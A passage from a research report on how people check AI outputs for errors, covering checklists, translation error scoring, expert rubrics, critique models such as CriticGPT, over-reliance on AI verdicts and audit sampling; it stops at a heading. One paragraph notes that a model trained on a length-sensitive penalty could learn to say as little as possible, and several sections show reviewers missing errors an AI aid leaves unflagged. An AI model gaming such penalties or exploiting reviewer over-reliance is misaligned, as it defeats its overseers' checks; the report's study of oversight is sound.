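The list also lacked three kinds of hallucination that scientists found in the first stage: invented equations, false technical content, and false background knowledge. One answer said that a diffractive optic works by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, when it works by diffraction. Two or three people noticed each kind, and the researchers added all three to the final version. If the scientists had started with the list, they might have concentrated on its questions and never mentioned these errors.

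The scientists also found the 34 questions tiring. Anyone who applied all of them to each of 12 answers would have about 18 seconds for each of the 408 questions, even using the full two hours.

### A second look or a better list

The same people judged the same answers twice, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a second look without a new list. Professional translators marked errors in machine-translated news and later reviewed their own marks, which they could delete, change or add to. For every 100 errors they had first marked, they deleted about 10 and added 30 in Chinese-to-English translations, or 41 in English-to-German ones.

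The list probably explains much of the increase in the number of scientists who noticed fabricated citation details. A second look can clearly find a good number of missed errors, but it would have to be unusually effective to produce such a large increase when, for most other errors, the number rose by two or fewer. To measure the list's effect, researchers could randomly give some reviewers the list and ask others simply to look again.

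The closest experiments come from software, where programmers check one another's code before using it. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, had 150 people, most of them experienced developers, review code with two security flaws: an error message that exposed sensitive information and a weak cryptographic algorithm. One group received no special instructions, and a second was asked to look for security problems. Two more groups were asked the same and given a checklist, either a general one or a short one written for that code.

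Asking people for a security review made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. Adding either of two checklists did not significantly improve on the request alone, even though people saw a warning if they tried to finish with items unanswered.

Perhaps the instruction "check the citations" would have helped the NASA scientists as much as 34 questions did. A list is useful when it includes a check the reviewer can do but wouldn't have thought of. It helps less when the reviewer already knows what to look for but can't recognise it.

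Older experiments mostly found no advantage for checklists either. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 35% of the defects with a checklist and 43% without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Two earlier experiments that it cites, on documents describing what software should do, also found no advantage. But Braz and colleagues mention an experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised half as many false alarms.

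Reminding peer reviewers what to check has not helped much either. Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, ran two randomised trials with medical journals. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed reviewers a list of ten important items that authors often report badly, and asked them to request whatever was missing. Published reports of clinical trials covered 69.3% of the items adequately when reviewers had received the list and 66.6% when they had not. For published trial plans, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The outcome depended on what authors and editors did with the reviews, so reviewers may have noticed gaps that remained in the published articles.

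### Weighing errors by severity in translation

Translation researchers have the most experience with marking errors in the text. Many use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from two European research projects. In the version that Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed, professional translators mark up to five errors in each segment of text. They give each error a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. The score for a segment is

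25N + 5M + m + 0.1p.

M is the number of major errors, p is the number of minor punctuation errors, and m is the number of other minor errors. N is 1 if the segment is too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors, and 0 otherwise. A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible score is 25. Purely subjective objections add nothing to the score.

The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The choice does not show that readers mind a mistranslation five times as much as an awkward phrase, and a developer who marks errors in medical answers might want a much larger weight.

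The weights make a large difference to how much each type of error affects the score. In translations from English to German, punctuation accounted for 20% of the errors that translators marked but less than 2% of the machine systems' average score. Mistranslations accounted for a third of the errors and more than half of the score.

Freitag and colleagues applied the method to translations from a 2020 competition. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowdworkers had ranked a human translation last of nine. Professionals who marked errors ranked the human translations ahead of every machine. For English to German, where the original raters were researchers and translators, a human translation that deliberately avoided literal wording rose from tenth place to third.

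Much of the change probably came from using professional translators rather than from marking errors. When a separate group of professionals gave each segment a single score from 0 to 6, their scores ranked the systems in nearly the same order as error marking did. The crowdworkers had also compared the English translations with a reference translation, whereas the professionals worked from the Chinese. For individual segments, the professionals' results from the two methods agreed only moderately, with a correlation of about 0.5. The choice of method may therefore matter more for finding out what is wrong with a particular answer than for ranking models.

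Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a cheaper method. Annotators mark errors as major or minor without naming the type, and then give the segment an overall score from 0 to 100. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per paragraph, compared with 49 for full MQM. The method also doesn't require annotators trained in MQM, who can cost twice as much.

To check that annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced parts of some translations with random words, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators marked 76% of these passages with full MQM and 56% with the cheaper method. With the cheaper method, they gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time, so some must have noticed nonsense they didn't mark. Different people used the two methods, so the methods may not explain all of the difference. Still, professionals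 using full MQM left about a quarter of the nonsense unmarked, and a plausible error, such as a wrong date, is surely harder to spot.

The MQM formula causes a further problem if the texts differ in length. Kocmi and colleagues point out that repeating a text and its errors doubles the penalty, although the translation quality is the same. A model trained to minimise the total penalty could learn to say as little as possible. Dividing the penalty by the number of claims would remove that incentive but reward padding with easy true claims.

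### Smaller judgments and closer agreement

Reviewers often disagree about which words are wrong. When Kocmi and colleagues asked the same annotators to repeat their MQM work two months later, the new marks overlapped with the old ones only 29% of the time. Two groups of professionals who marked the same translations found an average of 0.53 and 3.37 errors per segment.

Agreement improves when researchers combine the marks into scores. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of 0.58 between MQM annotators for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, and says this is significantly better than for methods that ask for a single score.

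*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement for summaries of long documents. Some reviewers gave each summary one score for how well the original supported it. Others judged it clause by clause, and the researchers calculated the share of supported clauses. The standard deviation between reviewers was lower with clause-by-clause judging, falling from 18.5 points out of 100 to 6.8 for summaries of short stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for summaries of biomedical papers. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order.

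Averaging alone can produce much of this improvement. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each reviewer has a 10% chance of misjudging any one of them. Their final scores would have a standard deviation of only 6.7 points, because most of the mistakes cancel out.

It also helps to reconcile this result with *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), in which people grading students' answers to online research tasks agreed less on individual criteria than on the total score. Developers can use the totals to compare two models, but to train a model to avoid a particular error, they need the individual judgments to be right.

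### Marked passages as training data

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used annotators' judgments of individual errors to train reward models. Annotators received a question, some reference passages and one answer from a small model. They marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked facts that were wrong or unsupported by the passages, and noted missing information. Each of these three groups of errors had its own reward model.

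The factual reward model added 0.5 points for each sentence it classified as free of factual errors and subtracted 0.5 for each of the others. Suppose each claim in the ten-claim answer takes up one sentence and the reward model flags only the two false ones. The answer scores 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 points, compared with 5 if it had no errors. The reward model also applies each penalty at the sentence that caused it, whereas ordinary RLHF gives one reward for the whole answer.

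Annotators found fewer factual errors in answers from the model trained this way than in answers from one trained on preferences. When they compared overall quality on 200 questions, they favored the first model about 61 times and the second 49 times, with 90 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Marking errors took about four times as long per answer as collecting preferences. The researchers say marking takes no longer because both tasks took about six minutes per question, but in that time an annotator either marked one answer or compared four. Annotators were also given the relevant passages, so they didn't have to search for sources. Marking the same errors in an ordinary chatbot answer would take longer.

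The experiment also tested the effect of leaving a type of error out of training. Without the factual reward, the reward model judged 64% of sentences free of factual errors, compared with 82.5% for the full method and 73.5% before this training began. Accuracy fell because answers that ignored the reference passages did better on relevance. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer and copied large parts of the passages.

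### Expert rubrics and what they leave out

A rubric can be much more specific than a general list of error types, because an expert can write criteria for a single question. The best-known example is HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers. *ClinAlign* (2026) describes it as 5,000 conversations involving patients and clinicians. Each criterion has a positive or negative number of points, and a reviewer or a model records whether the answer meets it (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

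A rubric might give 5 points for the correct dose of a drug and 3 for advice to see a doctor, and subtract 5 for recommending a second drug that is dangerous to take with the first. An answer that gets all of this right earns the full 8 points even if it invents a statistic about side effects, because no criterion covers invented statistics.

Most rubric criteria describe what an answer should include. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, with a median of 12 criteria per summary. About 70% of the 41,180 criteria described content the answer should contain, and the rest described content it should avoid. Rubrics are therefore good at catching omissions. An expert can also anticipate common mistakes, but not every false claim a model might invent. If a rubric covers six of the claims in the ten-claim answer, and the two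 false claims are a random pair, it has only a one-in-three chance of covering both.

Newer rubrics address other weaknesses. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions. Its score adjusts for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) provides 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. ProfBench and PRBench apply expert rubrics to other professional work.

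*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's experts chose and weighted its criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. It instead generates criteria automatically from medical guidelines. This makes the source of each criterion easier to trace, though guidelines are no more useful than expert judgment for predicting what a model will make up.

Rubrics also move much of the human effort from reading answers to writing criteria, because a language model usually does the grading. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1. Researchers can compare its grades with more than 60,000 by physicians, but the physicians' grades cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share. In the study of Google's summaries, 85% of the criteria were specific to one conversation, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the grader applies most of them.

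It is not yet clear how much the experts add. On one HealthBench measure in *ClinAlign*, training with automatically drafted rubrics raised a model's score from 5.2 to 21.2, and training with physician-revised rubrics raised it to 22.9. But HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it cannot detect errors that its criteria leave out. An easy precaution is to ask reviewers for open-ended comments before they see the rubric, which is how the NASA scientists found the three kinds of hallucination missing from their list.

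## Highlights, evidence and machine critiques as aids to checking

A rubric can remind a reviewer to check the references, but it won't show which one is fake. Software can try to help reviewers find such errors by highlighting doubtful words, showing a source beside each claim, giving arguments for and against a claim, or writing a complete critique of the answer. These aids reduce how much a reviewer has to search, but the reviewer may also stop searching wherever the aid finds nothing.

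### When flags help and when they backfire

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how unsure a model is about each passage of its answer, warns that users may assume unmarked text has passed a check. The risk is greatest for false claims that a model makes consistently. If the model gives the same wrong date every time, a program that looks for inconsistency will leave the date unmarked.

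A short formula shows when an aid is worth having despite this risk. Let h be the share of errors that the aid flags, d1 the detection rate for flagged errors and d0 the detection rate for unflagged ones. The overall detection rate is then

h·d1 + (1 − h)·d0.

If reviewers find a share u of the errors without the aid, the aid raises detection only when

h > (u − d0) / (d1 − d0).

Suppose reviewers find half of all errors unaided. With the aid, they find 90% of the flagged errors but only 30% of the unflagged ones, because they read the rest less carefully. To improve overall detection, the aid then has to flag more than one third (0.2/0.6) of the errors. If it flags a fifth of them, detection falls from 50% to 42%, and if it flags three quarters, detection rises to 75%. The more reviewers trust the aid, the larger the share of errors it has to flag. If they find only 10% of unflagged errors,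 it has to flag more than half of all errors.

Current detectors may well meet that standard. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector that prompts a language model marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages labelled as false, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 classified 64% of the missed passages as mistakes in the human labels. Without those, coverage would be about 89%. Coverage is probably lower in ordinary use, however, because the benchmark's errors are departures from a reference text and many chatbot answers come without one.

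The formula leaves out false alarms, so an aid that highlighted every word would have an h of 1 and still be useless.

### Highlighting doubtful words

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to fix three short pieces of faulty code from OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer worked on one piece without highlights and one with each of two kinds of highlighting, and had ten minutes per piece.

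Probability highlights marked the tokens to which Codex had assigned a relatively low probability. These highlights are easy to produce, but an unlikely token is not necessarily wrong. A variable name, for example, may have a low probability because many other names would work. Edit highlights marked the tokens that at least four of six earlier programmers had changed when they fixed the same code.

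| Average per task | No highlights | Probability highlights | Edit highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights. They were also 40 seconds faster with edit highlights than with no highlights, but that difference could be due to chance, as could all the differences in tests passed. The time limit may have hidden part of the benefit, since 70% of programmers ran out of time without highlights and 44% did with edit highlights. But the edit highlights were close to a best case, because other people had already found the problems.

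The edit highlights led programmers to change more of the marked code, without any clear effect on how much they changed elsewhere. Programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged when they had highlights, and 79.3% of all tokens unchanged when they had none. These figures are not directly comparable, because the second includes the tokens that most needed fixing. Programmers without highlights left 53.5% of those tokens unchanged. Since those tokens made up roughly 23% of the code, the programmers must have left about 87% of the rest unchanged, the same share as with highlights.

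Results from one task weakly suggest that programmers over-relied on edit highlights, though there were too few participants to be conclusive. Deleting a single highlighted zero made the code pass every test but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers with highlights made this mistake, compared with two of the eleven without, and they submitted their code slightly sooner.

*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights with 24 professional translators, who corrected machine translations of medical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian or Dutch. Six worked without highlights. The others saw highlights based on a trained error detector, on the translation model's own uncertainty, or on changes that at least two out of three other professionals had made.

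None of these highlights made translators consistently faster. Compared with their own work without highlights, two thirds of the translators who used them were up to twice as slow on medical texts, and the same proportion were up to three times as fast on social media posts. Highlights based on professionals' corrections had only modestly different effects from automated ones, which suggests that improving a detector's accuracy may not make its users much faster.

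### Critiques from a model

A critique explains what is wrong as well as where. The best-known early system is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from a GPT-4 model and described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could more easily tell a useful critique from a merely plausible one.

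To produce a critique, the system generated up to 28 candidates and chose the one with the highest value of

reward + k × number of highlighted passages.

Increasing k produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. The researchers did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code, either from scratch or starting from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete. The median review took about 50 minutes. Those given the comments missed fewer serious problems than those who worked alone, though their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The aided contractors raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT but more than the unaided ones. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones.

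McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference suggests that critics can find answers worth a second look. It does not measure how much a critique helps a person find errors, because the contractors who saw critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

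Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested more directly the risk that reviewers miss errors an aid doesn't flag. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. Developers had no aid in a third of the reviews and started from a GPT-4 review in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as automatically generated.

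| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of planted problems found | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average number of problems reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

The GPT-4 reviews mentioned 42% of the planted problems on average, and developers kept 89% of all the problems GPT-4 raised. If they kept the planted ones at the same rate, they must have found only about 22% of the planted problems that GPT-4 had missed:

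(0.50 − 0.42 × 0.89) / 0.58 = 0.22.

That is far below the unaided rate of 50%, and the help they got with flagged problems was just enough to offset the difference. The calculation is rough, since it mixes averages with medians, and GPT-4 may have missed problems that people also find hard. But the developers' comments are consistent with it. Across all their reviews, developers without an aid commented on 484 different lines of code, while those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371.

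Each group had only 24 reviews, so the GPT-4 reviews could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem, and the longer times could be due to chance. Still, the developers with the complete review saved no time, even though all its comments were right, because they had to read and check them. The extra problems that GPT-4 found were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at 1.6 on average, on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

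Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the automated review only after the developer has finished a manual one. This takes more time, but developers should still find as many of the problems the automated review misses as they would without it. If a developer finds half of the problems alone, GPT-4 flags 42% of the rest, and the developer accepts 89% of those correct comments, detection rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 × 0.89, or about 69%. This assumes that GPT-4 is as likely to notice a problem the developer missed as any other.

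### Sources that few people open

A link beside a claim reduces the work of finding a source, but the reviewer still has to open and read it, and most people using chatbots don't. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that participants in its user study hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Participants were still satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references. Paid raters instructed to check facts might open more links.

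Unopened links can affect how people judge an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people submitted questions to a website and received answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant, and others were taken at random from earlier queries. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust, perhaps because of what they found or because they already had doubts.

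*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how sources could reduce over-reliance if people use them to verify the answer, or increase it if people take them as a sign of credibility. A citation that nobody opens works as a surface feature, like bold text. An obvious alternative is to show the reviewer the relevant passage.

### Whether evidence misleads less than a verdict

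Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. To test this, researchers can look at the claims the AI got wrong. If people judge those claims less accurately with the AI's help than without it, they are relying on it too much.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did this with 80 crowdworkers in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims, half false, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Another saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) had based on those passages. A fourth saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim, and the last saw both the passages and the explanation.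 The table gives the share of claims people judged correctly.

| What people saw | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with ChatGPT's explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% with the claim alone. They took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, so they probably did not notice the errors.

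Showing the passages as well did not reliably fix this, although people spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so were evidently reading them. Showing arguments for both sides reduced over-reliance, but people then lost much of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. Part of the problem was that ChatGPT could argue convincingly for false claims. For example, it supported the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers by simply repeating that he ranked third, when he actually ranked fifth.

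*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test at Google DeepMind, using sentences from real answers by its Gemini models. The AI assistant in the test split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the assistant's confidence.

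Ten groups of online raters, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of this output or none of it. The main results cover 280 difficult sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. Its verdict was right on 60.5% of them, while unaided raters were right 69.3% of the time.

Search results with quotations raised accuracy to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a significant improvement. When the assistant's verdict was right, raters with the quotations scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% unaided. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, so there was no sign of over-reliance. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict scored 86% when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled raters. A verdict alone did no significant harm, so a verdict may be most persuasive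 when something else supports it. Two opposing cases, each with its own verdict, neither helped nor harmed. Raters may have ignored them because they were twice as long as the next longest form of help.

Both experiments therefore support the claim that evidence causes less over-reliance than a verdict with an explanation. But evidence also helps less when the AI is right, so the better choice depends on how often that is. Suppose the accuracy figures from Si and colleagues stay the same whatever share q of the AI's verdicts is correct. People with the explanation are then right with probability 0.87q + 0.35(1 − q), and people with the passages with probability 0.79q + 0.54(1 − q). The explanation is better than the passages only if q is above about 70%, but above about 73% people would do better still by accepting every verdict. A person with a verdict and an explanation therefore does better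 than both alternatives only between those two values. The exact range means little because the groups had 16 people each, but the calculation shows why a verdict can be useful and still leave the reviewer with little to add.

Evidence can also mislead, because the program that chooses which passages to show may leave out the one that matters. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the ten passages contained everything needed to judge the claim 81.5% of the time, and people did much worse when something was missing. Jain and colleagues point out that their assistant may have found good evidence and then drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Their figures for wrong verdicts therefore do not measure the effect of bad evidence.

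Raters need time to use evidence. In a follow-up experiment, raters with search results and quotations judged 14.8 sentences per hour, or about one every four minutes. Few raters of long chatbot answers have close to four minutes for each claim.

The follow-up was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers accepted the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the raters' majority vote elsewhere. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no assistance. The raters' earlier practice may account for some of the difference between 89.3% and 91.3%, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy.

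By a third round, practice had raised unaided accuracy in the same pool of raters from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and quotations no longer gave them a significant advantage. Showing them the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences. An aid that helps new raters may therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

### Experiments with newer models

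*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to other subjects, with more than 420 online participants and GPT-5-mini. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, participants saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance.

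The researchers interpret this as over-reliance. But people's accuracy did not fall even when the model was wrong, so it isn't over-reliance by the stricter test of whether people do worse than they would alone. The aid apparently gave people better answers to copy without making them much better at rejecting bad ones. People also tended to favour the model's first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

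Another aid in the same experiment broke each question into smaller ones, and people answered the ones the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 10 points on questions that required a web search and by 25 on questions about long texts. It did not improve when the task was to spot deception. For example, the model broke a question about a suspicious gardening conversation into smaller questions about gardening, so nobody was asked whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive.

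*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports better results with an aid that gives recommendations. Participants checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers were less accurate than the AI on every requirement, but reviewers with the AI's help were more accurate than it on most of them. Aided reviewers accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided reviewers had answered correctly, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from its wrong ones. The results may be better because a court file contains much of what a reviewer needs to check a recommendation, whereas someone reading a chatbot's explanation often has nothing to compare it with.

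## Dividing limited checking time and measuring what was missed

Even with good aids, a reviewer who has 15 minutes cannot check everything in two long answers. Someone has to decide what to check first and what to leave unchecked, and then find out how many errors the reviewer missed.

### Ranking checks by harm prevented per minute

A sensible order starts with the checks that prevent the most harm per minute. For each kind of check,

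priority = error rate × harm × detection rate ÷ minutes.

The error rate is the chance that an item of this kind is wrong. Harm is how much damage the error would do if left in, on any scale the developer likes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Check | Error rate | Harm | Detection rate | Minutes | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited work exists | 0.15 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
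| Whether a claim is true | 0.10 | 10 | 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| Whether the format is right | 0.02 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with limited time do better to check citations before claims. A false claim does twice as much harm as a bad citation, but it takes three times as long to check. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes for an answer with four citations and ten claims. If she starts with the citations, she can check all of them, five claims and the format, which prevents 6.4 units of harm on average. If she starts with the claims, she can check six claims and two citations, which prevents 5.6.

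A check has lower priority once someone has done it. If a claim passes a check that catches 70% of errors, the chance that it is false drops from 10% to 0.03/0.93, or about 3.2%. A second check of the same quality then has a priority of 0.15, so the reviewer should check the format before she checks any claim twice. Mathematicians have a similar rule for finding an object in one of several boxes, which is to always search next where the chance of finding it per minute is highest.

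The rule treats each item separately, which is a simplification. A reviewer who finds an invented citation has good reason to expect more errors in the surrounding claims than she did before.

### Why the error rates must come from random audits

Developers who take their error rates from records of past reviews can underestimate them, because those records contain only the errors that someone found. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and reviewers look up only 50 claims. About five of those will be false, and the reviewers will catch three or four. The recorded error rate would then be about 0.35%, which gives claims a priority of 0.02, far below format. Reviewers who follow this ranking will check even fewer claims and find fewer errors.

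A random audit avoids this circularity. The developer picks outputs at random and gives skilled people enough time to check everything in them, including the parts that ordinary reviewers skip.

Quality Magazine, a trade publication, recommends sampling to laboratories for a similar reason. Its example of a useful result is an error rate of 2.8%, with 95% confidence that the true rate is between 1.9% and 4.1%. An interval that narrow requires a sample of about 900 items. Careful fact-checking costs $7.50 per claim in the example at the start of this report, so auditing 900 claims would cost $6,750.

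The choice of items has to be random. In 2001, the Journal of Accountancy described research that found bias in samples auditors had picked by hand, and it advised them to use random selection for critical work. Someone who picks "typical" chatbot answers for an audit might introduce a similar bias by avoiding the long ones.

An audit can also measure the detection rate if auditors recheck claims that reviewers passed. Suppose reviewers flag 60 of 1,000 claims, 45 of them correctly. Auditors recheck a random 94 of the 940 passed claims and find five errors, which suggests about 50 errors among all 940. The estimated detection rate is 45/(45 + 50), or 47%. Because this estimate rests on only five errors found in the recheck, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 70%. Auditors miss errors too, so a second person should recheck some of their work.

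### Letting a model choose what people review

Developers can also save time by having people skip some items entirely. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, people rated only the 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence. At the first experiment's pace and an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, that is about 61 hours of work, compared with about 420 for all 1,918 sentences.

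On the full set, unaided raters were less accurate than the AI, at 80.6% by majority vote. Adding their ratings still improved on the AI's 87.7%, because they did better than the AI on the sentences they received. The gain is the share of items that people rate multiplied by their advantage on those items:

280/1,918 × (71.3% − 60.5%) = 1.6 percentage points.

An AI's low confidence is not enough to justify sending an item to a person, because the review wastes that person's time if people find the same items just as hard as the AI does.

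More than half of the AI's mistakes were in sentences that this method doesn't send to raters. The AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that raters received. Even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. A developer who routes by confidence should therefore also audit some of the confident ratings.

*ACT as Human* (2025) examines how such oversights affect training data. In its system, a language model labels the data, and a critic model flags doubtful labels for people to correct. If 85% of the first labels are right, a perfect critic would send people only 15% of the items. The actual critic missed some wrong labels, so models trained on the data did slightly worse. Adding 10% to the human review budget nearly closed this gap on four of six datasets and significantly narrowed it on the other two.

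*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) divides labelling work in online retail more finely. Some items get a quick answer from a model, others get a slower answer with explicit reasoning, and people review the items where both kinds of answer are unreliable. The evaluation treats the human label as correct, which the paper lists as a limitation. If reviewers miss many errors, sending them more items will look more successful than it is.

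Developers collecting preference data can choose which responses to compare. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) tested several ways of choosing them in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*. Their best method borrows from Swiss tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar records, and selects the pairs likely to be most informative. It significantly outperformed the other methods when the budget was small. But this only helps developers learn raters' preferences sooner, including any preference for an answer whose errors the raters missed.

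In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) consider how to divide a fixed budget between correct labels and preferences over AI outputs. Their method learns the division from data, and they prove that its estimates approach the best possible precision as the dataset grows. Developers face a similar problem with factual accuracy, where a verified label costs much more than a preference.

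### Verifying a small share of a large dataset

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs collected from public sources. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. The company Skywork AI used fewer than 20 trained annotators, and some of the researchers helped. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70.

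In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model and tested it on pairs that people had verified. They then searched the unverified pool for similar pairs, taking more where the reward model had done badly. For each verified pair, they took up to 8 similar pairs if the reward model gave the correct choice a probability p of 0.5 or less, and up to 8(1 − p), rounded up, if p was higher. They therefore took up to four similar pairs when p was 0.6, and at most one when p was 0.95. A group of LLMs labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. After the last round, reward models and LLMs sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work.

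One experiment compared three ways for people to verify pairs. The scores are averages over several benchmarks that test whether a reward model prefers the better response.

| What annotators had | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No verification (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also an LLM's notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
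| Also the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

The full protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and have an LLM run any code. They could consult LLMs but had to make the final judgment themselves.

The three groups contained different pairs, and reward models trained on them beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from plain human judgment could be due to the choice of pairs, but the gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way. This is useful evidence for requiring raters to check facts instead of merely permitting it. The evidence is indirect because the protocol added several tools at once and the researchers measured benchmark scores, not how many errors people found.

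LLMs that filtered the pairs without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1. Over all eight rounds, the reward model reached 83.0 with human guidance and 74.5 without it, compared with 72.2 on the unfiltered data. The LLMs were mostly from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may need less guidance.

The finished reward models were also less influenced by style. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer has the better style, and the difference in content can be as small as a changed word that makes a statement false. On these pairs, Skywork's earlier 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the better answer 49.3% of the time, while the new model of the same size did so 86.5% of the time. Human verification explains only part of the improvement, since the new model also had far more training data.

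### Planted errors at airports

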